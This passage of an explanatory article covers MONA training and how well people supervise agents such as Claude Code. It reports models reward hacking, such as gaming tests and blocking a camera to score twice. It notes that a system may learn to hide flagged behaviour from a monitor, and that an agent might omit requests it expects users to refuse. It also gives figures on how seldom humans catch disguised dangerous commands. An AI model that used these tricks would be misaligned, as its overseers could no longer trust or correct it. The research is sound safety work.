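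Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat this way. Across ten training runs, it earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. MONA used the same rewards, except that the program's score no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, so an operator who compared only the rewards would have chosen the worse method.

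The researchers had told the model to write incorrect programs at first, so that training had something to improve. Each task also had only two steps, and MONA would not have stopped the model from cheating within the second, for example by writing a program that recognised the test questions and returned stored answers.

A simpler experiment used longer sequences. A learner on a small grid earned one point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every move. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. The learner could score twice by first obstructing the camera's view and then pushing in two blocks. Scoring once in 8 moves would earn 0.92 points, while scoring twice in 20 moves would earn 1.80.

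*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original project's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. MONA never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

The overseer's forecasts were perfect here because they came from a policy that already did the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts, the learner had to consider more of its own future rewards to do the task well, but if it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, they could find a limit on how far it looked ahead that let it do the task well without blocking the camera. In a third experiment, with simulated loan applications, multi-step reward hacking again appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA.

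### Foresight or hindsight

MONA requires the overseer to judge an action before seeing what it leads to. In one task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result instead. After each action by the learner, a fixed model finished the task, and the final score served as the approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the learner found first steps that led the fixed model to exploit the faulty score. In the incentive diagram, arrows again led from the action through later events to its approval.

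This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' remedy for the shopping chatbots, which was to rate advice after the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues regard such misleading advice as single-step reward hacking. They expect that, for future systems far more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step tricks in other ways. Hindsight is probably riskiest where the learner can influence how the outcome looks. For example, an agent that manages a company's accounts could do this if it also writes the reports people use to judge its work.

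Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, which the table gives from safest to least safe.

| The overseer approves an action if | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| It would help the overseer finish the task personally | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts that it will help the learner finish the task | Excludes plans whose point the overseer can't see |
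| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, expects it to help | The forecaster may expect a high score without revealing that it depends on a trick |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and scores well | The action may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The learner finishes the task in a simulation and scores well | Approves any trick that works in the simulation |
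| The learner finishes the real task and scores well | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right one in many cases.

Since no operator has perfect forecasts, a practical system would probably have to learn what to approve. Heath tried this in the camera game. One small model learned to predict how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and a second learned to predict how likely it was to lead to the camera trick. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the learner never used the trick, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

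That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. A learner that can barely push blocks is unlikely to discover the trick, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath makes the same point and notes that most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a useful learner or brought the trick back.

### Giving up move 37 but still beating imitation

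Farquhar and colleagues concede that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. The learner would have been trained on the professionals' low rating of the move, and the win that followed would not have changed that. Giving up such moves has no benefit in Go, where the score correctly measures success. Christiano has described the same dilemma with an AI system that justifies a particle accelerator design with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large set of possible designs.

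In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the system may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it.

A MONA learner can still outperform an expert. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward that the expert would collect from situation *s* onwards, and suppose the overseer's approval of an action is the value of *V* for the situation it leads to. An imitator copies the expert's action. A MONA learner takes the action with the highest value of

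*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(next situation).

The expert's action is one of the options, so the learner's choice is at least as good by this measure. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result, then guarantees that a learner choosing this way at every step collects at least as much total reward as the expert.

Suppose a Go professional would win 50% of the time after their natural move and 54% after a move they would have overlooked. If the overseer forecasts both figures correctly, the learner plays the second move. It can make a small gain like this at every turn, and these may add up to a large one over a game. The overseer only has to recognise the better move, as with AlphaGo's 40th move in the fifth game.

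The guarantee depends on accurate forecasts, and even with them the overseer would not favour move 37 if the expert couldn't follow it up. MONA would find the best possible policy if the overseer could forecast the results of perfect play, but few overseers who need such a learner could do that.

An operator could also repeat the process, each time replacing the expert in the forecasts with the improved learner. Each round might make the learner stronger, but the forecasts would increasingly depend on plans that only the learner could carry out, so the method would lose much of its protection.

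### When people nearly always say yes

People also approve single actions when they supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was a simple example for a long time. By default, it asked the user before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

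The approval rate can't show that this is happening. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A careful user might approve 97% of them, refusing the 10 dangerous ones and 290 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. A careless user who refused 300 at random would also approve 97%, but would probably approve all 10 dangerous ones.

To tell them apart, a test has to include requests that people should refuse. The software vendor Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

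If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless requests, as users do overall, they did better than chance when they caught 17% of the dangerous ones, but barely better once they caught only 5%. An approval is therefore weak evidence of safety. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 1,100 approved requests is dangerous. With the classifier's catch rate and the same overall share of refusals, it would be about 1 in 8,800.

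These answers are also poor training data. When 97% of them are yes, each carries at most about 0.19 bits of information on average, out of a possible one bit. A yes doesn't show whether the user understood the command or just wanted to get on with their work. Training an agent to treat every approved command as one that people judged good would be risky.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single requests without thinking. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 steps, they would object to at least one of them 39% of the time, without reading any more carefully.

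With experience, people approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. According to the news site Blockchain News's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

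This looks like growing trust combined with closer attention at important moments. But manual approval was the default, according to The Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Interrupting an agent works well for programming, where people can usually undo a change, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

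In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude decides which actions to allow, and safeguards check them before they run. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent needs fewer interruptions, but the test with dangerous commands suggests that constant manual approval gave little protection. The classifier isn't enough by itself either, since it missed 11% of those commands.

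### How large a step to approve, and which ones

Reviewers tire if they must approve every command, but they can't judge a whole project at once. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the reviewer can accurately evaluate, provided it is safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage by itself. This may allow long steps for a weak agent, but an agent far beyond human ability may have to take very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

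In training, an operator can also compromise by counting the rewards from the next few steps and relying on approval for everything after that. Counting more steps usually makes the learner more capable, but also gives it more room for multi-step tricks.

It is often better for a user to approve an agent's plan than each of its commands. Suppose a task takes 200 commands. Spending five seconds on each takes nearly 17 minutes, and five seconds is too short to understand a complicated command. In the same time, the user could spend ten minutes on the plan and more than a minute on each of the five riskiest commands. The agent should ask again if it departs from the plan. Something other than the agent should choose the risky commands, since the agent might leave out the ones it expects the user to refuse.

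A rough rule is to ask for approval when

chance the action is bad × chance the person catches it × damage it would do > cost of asking.

Asking for approval is worthwhile only if a bad action would do more than about $1,500 of damage, assuming that 1 action in 1,000 is bad, people catch 13.6% of the bad ones, and each request costs 20 cents in time and delay. If people catch only 5%, the threshold rises to $4,000. This favours asking about actions that are costly and hard to undo, such as deleting a customer database, and letting the agent work freely where people can reverse its mistakes. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, can make more mistakes harmless, though Anthropic's engineers point out that each new capability then needs its own configuration. Removing routine requests should also help people catch more of the bad actions in the requests that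 remain.

The chance of catching a bad action also depends on what makes it bad. A user who doesn't understand a database command may approve one that destroys data. The same user can easily say whether the agent may read a colleague's private messages, because that depends on values and takes little ability to predict technical effects. An operator could reasonably let a classifier handle most technical requests and still send those about values to a person.

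Christiano suggests that in high-stakes situations the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult the real person even when the agent can already predict the answer. That way, the agent will also ask when it wrongly believes it knows what the person wants. The operator can add an occasional harmless test request that people ought to refuse, and send fewer routine requests if people start approving the tests.
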